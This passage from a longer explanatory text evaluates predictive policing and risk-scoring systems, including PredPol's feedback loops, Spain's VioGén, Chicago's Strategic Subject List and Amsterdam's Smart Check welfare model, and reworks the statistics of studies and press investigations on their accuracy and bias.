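If 90 percent of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 90 percent of days but records only 10 percent of the crimes found there. The officer goes to B on the other 10 percent of days and records 90 percent of the crimes found there. The chance of adding a red ball is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times A's crime rate, and the chance of adding a black ball is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times B's, so the new balls reflect the districts' crime rates, not how often the officer patrols them. But if both districts had the same crime rate, the officer in this example would discard 82 percent of the crimes found.

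The researchers tested the correction on PredPol's formula, using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7 percent. In 300 simulations of a year of patrols, that area's share varied widely from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the correct figure with it, though with a lot of noise. A police force could apply the correction without seeing inside the program, because it changes only the records that go in.

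Reports from the public also weaken the loop, since people can call the police whether or not an officer is patrolling nearby. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, if crimes found by officers and crimes reported by residents count equally, Ensign and colleagues' equations give district B 53.6 percent of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4. In their simulations, however, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes. All these results assume that residents report crimes at the true rate in both districts.

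### Drug records in Oakland

Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's formula on Oakland's drug records. For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's.

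The researchers estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about equally common among racial groups. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When the researchers used the formula to choose places to patrol for each day of 2011, it targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. The formula reproduced the pattern already in the police records, and feedback played no part in this result.

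To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the recorded crime wherever the formula sent police and included the extra crimes in the data for the next forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and the lower rates elsewhere kept growing. This shows how the formula behaves if patrols find more crime, but the 20 percent increase was an assumption.

PredPol's defenders objected that the company didn't forecast drug crime or use arrest data. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the Oakland data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest. The researchers chose drugs because they could compare the police data with health surveys. Critics also pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent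 of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing.

The Oakland study is good evidence against using such a program on drug records, but weaker evidence about burglary and car theft, which police usually hear about from victims. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also advises against using arrest data in forecasts. Officers in the experiment made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so their patrols could have added very few arrests to the data.

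### Victims who don't call the police

Leaving out arrests doesn't make the records accurate. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, that asked whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 districts.

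The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones and fitted a formula like PredPol's to the rest. For each of 189 days, they used the formula to pick the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims (18 percent of residents) and the lowest reporting rate (13 percent of victims). The formula picked about a fifth as many hot spots there as the true amount of crime justified. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, it picked 26 percent too many. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported the crime, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

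These errors can't come from feedback, because the simulation had no patrols. They also don't depend on the aftershock formula, since a simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results. The researchers generated the crimes with the same kind of formula they later fitted, which should have made forecasting easier than in a real city.

Correcting for differences in reporting by dividing each district's forecasts by its reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of hot spots. But it often put them in the wrong squares, because reporting also varies by chance within a district. Few cities have reporting rates even at the district level. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of areas that have similar crime patterns. This could identify unusual areas to examine more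 closely, but it can't show how much crime went unreported there.

A police force also cannot assume that it knows which areas have the lowest reporting rates. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which 44 percent of assaults with a black offender and a black victim were reported, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairs.

### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues compared the program with human analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day the program and an analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each shift, and a random draw decided which of the two maps officers got. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered a total of 510 days across the three divisions. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and three others were on its board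 of advisers.

The researchers measured accuracy using maps that officers weren't using, since patrols might prevent the crimes the maps predicted. They did this in one Los Angeles division and two districts of Kent. The table shows the percentage of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

| Area | PredPol | Analyst | Busiest boxes of the past week | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
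| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

PredPol predicted more crime than the analysts in all three places. It also beat a simple map of the boxes with the most crime in the past week. But Mohler and colleagues didn't report results for a similar map based on the past year. That would have been a harder test, because the formula's background rate already reflects a year of crime and most of its boxes stayed the same from day to day.

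The effect on crime is less certain. On days with the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 percent. On days with the analysts' map, the estimated drop was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4 percent figure has a serious weakness. The draw determined which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They patrolled the boxes between calls, so they probably had more time to do so on quiet days. Low crime could therefore have led to more patrolling, rather than the other way round.

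Even without this problem, the trial doesn't show that the program prevented more crime than the analysts did. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) acknowledges that the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant.

### Arrests in the boxes

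Brantingham and colleagues also compared arrests during the trial on days with the program's map and days with the analysts' map. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly. Total arrests on the program's days were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

Inside the boxes, though, police made about twice as many arrests on the program's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in those boxes. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same for both kinds of box, and in the third they were lower in the program's boxes (8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent).

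This offers some reassurance that the program didn't make arrests more unequal than they were under the analysts. But the analysts' maps may have led to biased arrests too, and the study didn't cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The program and the analysts also took turns in the same divisions for less than a year, so the trial couldn't detect a feedback loop that builds up over several years.

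Jabri found a less reassuring pattern in a large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for their daytime PredPol maps, which moved some of the boxes. The program kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes they would otherwise have received after it.

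The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and the crime didn't seem to move to neighbouring boxes. But racial gaps in arrests grew. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people without a similar fall among black people. Arrests of black people in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, also seemed to rise.

Jabri's results suggest that feedback can run in either direction. If patrols prevent burglaries, a patrolled box will record fewer of them and may drop off the map. As in the asthma problem, the box looks safe because of the attention it gets. If patrols lead officers to record more minor offences, and the program counts them, the box will stay on the map. The choice of crimes to forecast therefore matters at least as much as the formula.

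### 23,631 forecasts in Plainfield

In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, examined the program's forecasts for 38 places and found that they disproportionately sent police to neighbourhoods with more low-income, black and Latino residents. In the 11 places that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the program had forecast a crime that day.

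Two years later it published a test of the program's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. Plainfield suited the test because its police had paid for the program but said they had rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so patrols would hardly have affected the results. The journalists had forecasts for 297 days in 2018, which they had found in unsecured online storage. They removed the 129 forecasts where an officer had visited the box during the shift, which left 23,631.

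A forecast counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. The boxes were supposed to be 500 feet across, but the journalists allowed 600 to make up for imprecise addresses.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts checked | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes correctly forecast | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of forecasts | 0.6% | 0.1% |

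The program predicted 34 of 336 reported crimes across all the types of crime it forecast. The Markup concluded that it did only slightly better than choosing locations at random.

We can check this by calculating how well random guesses would have done. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 of the enlarged boxes. The shifts lasted almost 12 hours, so we can divide the period into 594 half-days, which gives about 276,000 combinations of box and half-day. A random box would have contained a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05 percent of the time (139 out of 276,000), and a burglary about 0.04 percent of the time.

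The robbery and assault forecasts therefore succeeded about eleven times as often as random ones. That ratio slightly overstates their value, because some forecasts overlapped and the 32 correct ones covered only 20 crimes. Still, the same number of random boxes would have covered only about three. For burglary, the program's forecasts covered eight crimes and random boxes would have covered about four, a difference small enough that it could easily be luck. The Markup's verdict is about right for burglary but much too harsh for robbery and assault.

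The success rates also make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the crimes were so rare. Even if every robbery and assault had matched one forecast, the success rate would have been only 2.4 percent (139 out of 5,722). The actual rate still matters to an officer, who would have had to visit nearly 200 boxes to be in the right place once.

Random boxes are too easy a baseline to beat because some land where almost nothing happens. In the Kent test, PredPol did about 85 times as well as chance in Maidstone but only 3.5 times as well in Southwest Los Angeles. The most likely reason is that Maidstone covers more than ten times the area, so it has many more quiet places for a random box to land.

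People know without software that some streets have more crime than others. The Markup cites a Seattle study that found half of all incidents reported over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Those blocks had about eleven times the city's average rate, so a fixed list of them would have beaten random boxes by roughly as much as the robbery and assault forecasts did in Plainfield. The Seattle researchers chose the blocks with hindsight, so a list made in advance would do somewhat worse.

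A fairer test would mark the boxes with the most robberies in 2017, keep them fixed through 2018 and count the crimes that happened inside them. If the program did no better than this, the city was paying for information that its police already had. The Markup didn't run this comparison, but it quotes a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

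### A simulated year in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison over time by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore, which began using predictive policing around 2018. They compared PredPol's formula with hot-spot policing, in which officers go wherever recorded crime is densest. They tested two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of records and the other on the past year or more.

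The simulation starts on 1 January 2019 with the city's real crime records. Each day the program assigns officers to neighbourhoods, and the simulation then replays the real crimes from that day. Each officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers detect 75 percent of crimes there and three detect 87.5 percent. The program uses the crimes that officers detected, and any that residents reported, to make the next day's assignments.

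Semsar and colleagues ran each of eight settings 20 times. The settings had either 40 or 400 officers, covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and had residents report either 40 percent of crimes or none. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that police detected. They measured fairness by comparing Black and White neighbourhoods, and by how evenly police were spread across all neighbourhoods, both in absolute terms and relative to crime.

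On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police numbers in five settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. It also spread police most evenly in six. The one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

But PredPol's results got worse in more of the settings:

| Settings (out of 8) in which this happened over time | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
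|---|---|---|---|
| Police became less evenly spread | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police numbers grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most of the measures. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. A city might therefore choose PredPol after a one-month test but prefer a simple map after testing for several years.

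The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the simulation included. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the over-policed places (those with a larger share of police than of crime) were White neighbourhoods such as Canton and Mount Vernon. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations.

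This also explains why the racial gap sometimes shrank. In those cases, police had started concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and were moving towards neighbourhoods of the other. The gap could have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued.

Some of these results depend on how the simulation works. The first officer in a neighbourhood adds 50 percentage points to the detection rate and the second adds only 25, so any method that spreads officers out will tend to detect more crime. This may partly explain why PredPol was both the most even and the most accurate. Patrols in the simulation also don't deter crime, although Jabri's results suggest that real patrols prevent some. Simulated residents report the same share of crimes in every neighbourhood, which leaves out the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. The researchers also treated Baltimore's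 police records as a complete list of the city's crimes.

The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the exact figures because the simulation used the same assumptions for all three. It shows that replacing PredPol with an ordinary hot-spot map doesn't remove feedback. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run similar simulations with their own data before adopting a forecasting tool.

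### What police still use

Some police forces gave up on PredPol long before it closed. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland decided against predictive policing and that two other Californian cities, Milpitas and Richmond, ended their contracts with the company. But in a 2014 survey, 38 percent of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to introduce it within two to five years. Akpinar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such systems were widely used in Europe, the United Kingdom and China.

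When Geolitica closed, its engineers went to SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. SoundThinking moved Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it hadn't bought the source code for Geolitica's forecasting model, so police who switched can't assume that the results from Los Angeles or Plainfield apply to ResourceRouter.

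## Police risk scores for individuals: Spain's VioGén and Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Some police forces score people instead of places. Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Chicago police used a series of models between 2012 and 2019 to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Both forces hoped to step in before the violence happened, which makes the scores hard to test, because if a warning is correct and the protection works, no attack is recorded.

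### From an interview to a risk level

*Instrucción 1/2025* (Spanish Interior Ministry, 2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025 along with a new version of the software, VioGén 2. When police learn of violence against a woman, they interview her and try to check her account with witnesses, relatives and documents. An officer, never the woman, then fills in a form, marking each risk factor "yes", "no" or "don't know". Officers have up to 72 hours to revise the answers as they find out more.

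The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes an earlier form with 35 questions. They covered whether the man had used a weapon, whether he abused drugs or alcohol, and whether his threats had escalated in the past six months. Some answers, such as signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies, counted more than others.

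The software combines the answers and uses fixed cut-offs to turn the result into a risk level. It doesn't learn from new cases. Officers can raise the level if they know something the form leaves out, but they aren't allowed to lower it. At each level, the police must take certain measures in addition to those required at the levels below.

| Level | Main measures | Next assessment within |
|---|---|---|
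| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days with a court order in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional surveillance of her home, workplace and children's school; checks that the man obeys court orders | 30 days |
| High | Frequent surveillance of the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

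Earlier versions had a fifth level for women judged to face no appreciable risk. The ministry dropped it in 2025, acknowledging that some of these women had later suffered serious attacks. Removing the label avoids false reassurance but doesn't make the predictions more accurate. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), officials expect the new version to be more accurate because police must now enter more information. It also alerts courts to cases that could turn lethal and to men previously reported for violence against other women.

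### Women with low ratings

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her low risk. The police accepted the rating, as they do about 95 percent of the time, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. Police noted in a report that she had been tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours told journalists that police had never interviewed them.

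The journalists also reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022. The reports listed the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56 percent) as facing negligible or low risk.

VioGén's ratings seem to do better than chance once we account for how many women get a low one. In 2024, 83 percent of active cases had one of the two lowest levels. If that share was typical, the 17 percent of women rated medium or higher accounted for 44 percent of the deaths and were about four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings, despite having more protection. This estimate is rough, because ratings change over time and the deaths and active cases come from different years. Reports of further harm also rose with the rating, from about 8 percent of women rated negligible to 14 percent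 of those rated low.

So the score probably contains useful information about risk. But more than half of the deaths in the judicial reports were of women due the least protection. The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others involved a different partner. It declined to give the risk levels of all the women killed after an assessment.

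### Why deaths alone can't settle the question

Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed 247 of the 814,000 women in the system, or about 3 in every 10,000. Suppose a better tool could pick out 90 percent of these women in advance and wrongly flag only 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 41,000 women, including 222 of those killed. Police would have to guard 184 women for each one who would otherwise be killed. The ministry is therefore right that homicide is too rare to predict accurately.

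Deaths are also too few to show whether a new version works better. InSpain.news' *Spain's "lowest" year for gender killings still came with a warning* reports that only 10 of the 46 killings in 2025 followed an earlier complaint. The other 36 can't be used for the comparison, because police had no complaint from which to calculate a score. Suppose VioGén 2 is no better than its predecessor, so there is still a 56 percent chance that a woman who is killed had a low rating. In a year with ten such deaths, there is about a one in four chance that four or fewer of the women had low ratings, which officials could easily mistake for progress.

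### How protection hides correct predictions

Repeat attacks are common enough to count, but police try to prevent them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women with an extreme rating would be attacked again without protection. If protection prevents attacks on 300 of them, the records will show attacks on only 10 percent of the group. That is lower than the 14 percent reported for women with a low rating, so an evaluator might conclude that VioGén had ranked the two groups the wrong way round. For the same reason, asthma looked less dangerous than it was in the pneumonia records.

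This also makes it hard to compare VioGén with a possible replacement. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues, 2021) used more than 40,000 VioGén reports to train models that predict whether a woman will suffer no further attacks, one or two, or at least three. The best model builds an average profile for each group and assigns a new case to the closest. The researchers measured how well a model would protect women by adding three scores: the share of its "no further attacks" predictions that were correct, the share of women with three or more attacks whom it identified, and a combined measure for the middle group. The new model scored 1.59 out of 3, and VioGén scored 1.18.

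But the label includes only attacks that happened after the police responded. If VioGén correctly gave a woman a high rating and the police kept her safe, the rating counts as a mistake in the study. The new model has an advantage because it was trained on the outcomes of women who had already received protection. One of the researchers worked for the Interior Ministry, so the ministry has had reason to know about the approach, but the study isn't good evidence that switching models would save lives.

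Researchers could compare women just above a cut-off with women just below it. Their answers are nearly the same, but the women above it get more protection, so a difference in later attacks would show how much the extra protection helps. Researchers could then estimate the risk without it, at least for women near the cut-off. This is safer than withholding protection from women with high ratings, which would reveal their true risk but would be indefensible. VioGén's fixed cut-offs suit the comparison well, but researchers would need the underlying scores.

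The government says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007, and the ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall VioGén caused. The mix of women who go to the police may have changed, and a rise in reports of less serious violence could lower the rate by itself. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, thinks its effectiveness remains unclear.

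### An audit from outside

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered several times from 2018 to examine VioGén confidentially and free of charge. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing about it. Eticas then audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation and published the audit as *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).

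The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the auditors relied on interviews with survivors and on public information, including court data on women who had been killed. Of the women interviewed, 80 percent reported problems with VioGén and only 35 percent knew their risk score. The auditors also found that 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse to the police.

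This evidence can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. The women who agreed to an interview may have had worse experiences than others. Court data on killings leave out all the women who had the same ratings but came to no harm, so the auditors couldn't calculate a false positive rate. They also couldn't run their own inputs through the program.

The government has continued to refuse outside audits of the algorithm, according to the 2024 investigation. The ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* mentions an internal board that meets regularly to examine fatal cases. The 2025 rules require officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which should help with the lack of information that Eticas found. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) concludes that VioGén probably counts as high-risk under the EU's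 AI law, but this legal classification doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

### Chicago's list

In Chicago, outside researchers had much better access to police data. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List for RAND, a research organisation. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model for the police. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of the person's associates, and it gave recent links more weight. The score estimated the person's own risk of becoming a homicide victim, not their risk of shooting someone.

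In March 2013 the police sent district commanders the list, which named 426 people with some of the highest scores. The commanders had wide discretion and little guidance about what to do. Most told their officers to contact people on the list, either by visiting them or by approaching any they happened to see.

### RAND's comparison group

The police were unwilling to choose people for the list at random, although doing so would have made the evaluation much easier. But many people with high scores weren't on the list, partly because officials at headquarters used their own judgment and partly because some districts had more high-scoring people than others. Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim.

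The researchers used each unlisted person's record to estimate the chance, p, that the police would have listed them, and gave the person a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with an 80 percent chance counted as four people, and someone with a 20 percent chance counted as a quarter of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people in age, race and arrest history. Its average risk score was still lower (209 compared with 269), so the researchers adjusted for this difference separately.

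Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. But police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. This figure is very uncertain because it comes from nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. The study's standard error gives a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes, so luck alone could produce a result this strong about 1 time in 15.

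People on the list had more contact with police, but this didn't explain the additional arrests for shootings. The police said that officers looked for suspects in the list of likely victims after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues point out that this may have helped police catch people who had shot someone, but it didn't reduce the number of shootings. The study found no significant difference in arrests overall, although Privacy International's *Chicago violence prediction list fails to deliver* says that people on the list were arrested more often.

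Homicides across Chicago fell by about four a month when police introduced the list. The researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates in each of the six months before the real one. Every false date produced a larger fall, so the decline had started earlier and the list hadn't caused it.

Chicago's police correctly replied that the study hadn't tested the model. Saunders and colleagues say the same, but they do report that three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Listed people were more than 200 times as likely to be killed as residents without a criminal record, but 99.3 percent of them survived the year. The model's builders later reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This suggests a much better model, but the study also found that police had no effective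 way to help the people identified, and better predictions don't solve that problem.

### What the inspector general found

By the time RAND published its evaluation, the police were already using the fifth version of the list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined that version and its successor. Both estimated how likely someone was to be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. They used the person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence and weapons, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang membership.

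The small list had meanwhile grown into a database that every officer could consult. It included a score for everyone arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people by July 2018, but left out people who had been shot and never arrested. The scores also went nearly two and a half years without an update, so they didn't reflect new arrests, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old labels.

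Many Chicago officers didn't know what a score meant. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3 percent as confirmed members. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the model with different inputs. Police wrote scores into arrest reports, and commanders could use them to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. People who received an official warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had no convictions.

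Nobody had evaluated versions two to five. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019. They had used the models for seven years without ever receiving the working code from the institute.

### Relying on a score too much or too little

Spanish officers' 95 percent acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove automation bias, though it is often treated as proof. The officers fill in the form, so they may agree with the result because they reached the same view during the interview. They may also lack time for the extra work that raising a woman's risk level creates. A police union told the New York Times that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims.

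Individual court cases provide clearer evidence. In 2016 a judge denied Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a mother who asked a court to stop her former partner from visiting their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the case as low risk, and the father killed both girls seven months later. Officers make a similar mistake when they treat a possible face match as a firm identification.

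Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the program's. If Spanish police did this, researchers could count how often officers changed their minds after seeing the score and check whether the changes made their decisions better or worse.

In Chicago, by contrast, police often overlooked the list as a way to prevent violence during its first year. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers question commanders about crime in their districts. In 68.8 percent of them, nobody mentioned the list. John Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2016) that the programme "just got lost" among other efforts to reduce crime, until police needed to find suspects.

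Suppose 150 women in a town would be attacked again without police protection. Suppose also that the program gives 60 percent of them a high rating, officers act on 95 percent of those ratings, and protection works half the time. The police will then prevent about 43 attacks. If officers act on only 20 percent of the high ratings, they will prevent 9. Improving the program so that it gives 80 percent of the women a high rating would raise this to 12 if officers still acted on only 20 percent of the ratings.

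The 60 women whom the original program misses depend entirely on officers to overrule their low ratings. If the police response doesn't protect anyone, as seems to have happened in Chicago, even a perfect program will prevent no attacks. A held-out test measures only the 60 percent. To learn whether officers correct low ratings and whether their help prevents attacks, a police force has to run a trial that includes both.

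## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a bias that reversed in live use

Welfare offices also use scores to choose whom to investigate. Unlike police who prevent an attack, they usually find out whether a flag was right, because an investigator looks into the case. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a fraud score and investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city had accidentally left inside a file of charts. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often. In the same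 kind of test, it flagged people with poor Dutch, a proxy for ethnic origin, 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. The journalists never got the results of the investigations, so they couldn't tell how often the flags were wrong.

Amsterdam wanted to avoid a failure like this when it began designing its own tool, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, a national scandal broke over child care benefits. The government had used an algorithm to profile claimants, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted outside experts, tested the tool for bias and opened it to journalists. The city hoped to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated.

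### What the model computed

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening, while people would still investigate and make the final decision.

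The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. It chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable model that adds up a curve for each feature. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether city staff had found the case "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The training data also contained only people someone had chosen to investigate, so it included few ordinary applications.

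The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

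Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure was more practical too, since the city only had to check the flagged applications. The third measure also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

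The city's test also has a drawback. The table implies that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. A model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group would pass the test. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it would flag 37 percent of the non-Dutch and 28 percent of the Dutch, because such applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

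### A test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases to see which flags were right, and their findings had no effect on the applicants.

The model was biased by nationality and gender even though it used neither as an input. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

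The city also took the unusual step of checking its caseworkers for bias. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. It didn't try to correct the bias against men. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

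weight = (share of records in the group × share of records with the label) / share of records with both.

Suppose the training data had 500 applicants with a non-Western nationality and 500 with a Western nationality, and 300 of the non-Western applicants and 200 of the Western applicants were labelled worth investigating. Half of the applicants are non-Western and half have the label, so the weight for a non-Western applicant labelled worth investigating is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3, or 0.83. The other weights are calculated the same way.

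| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the training algorithm is less likely to favour proxies for nationality. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

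The correction seemed to work on the 2021 and 2022 applications. Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong, the fourth measure in the first table, also grew substantially.

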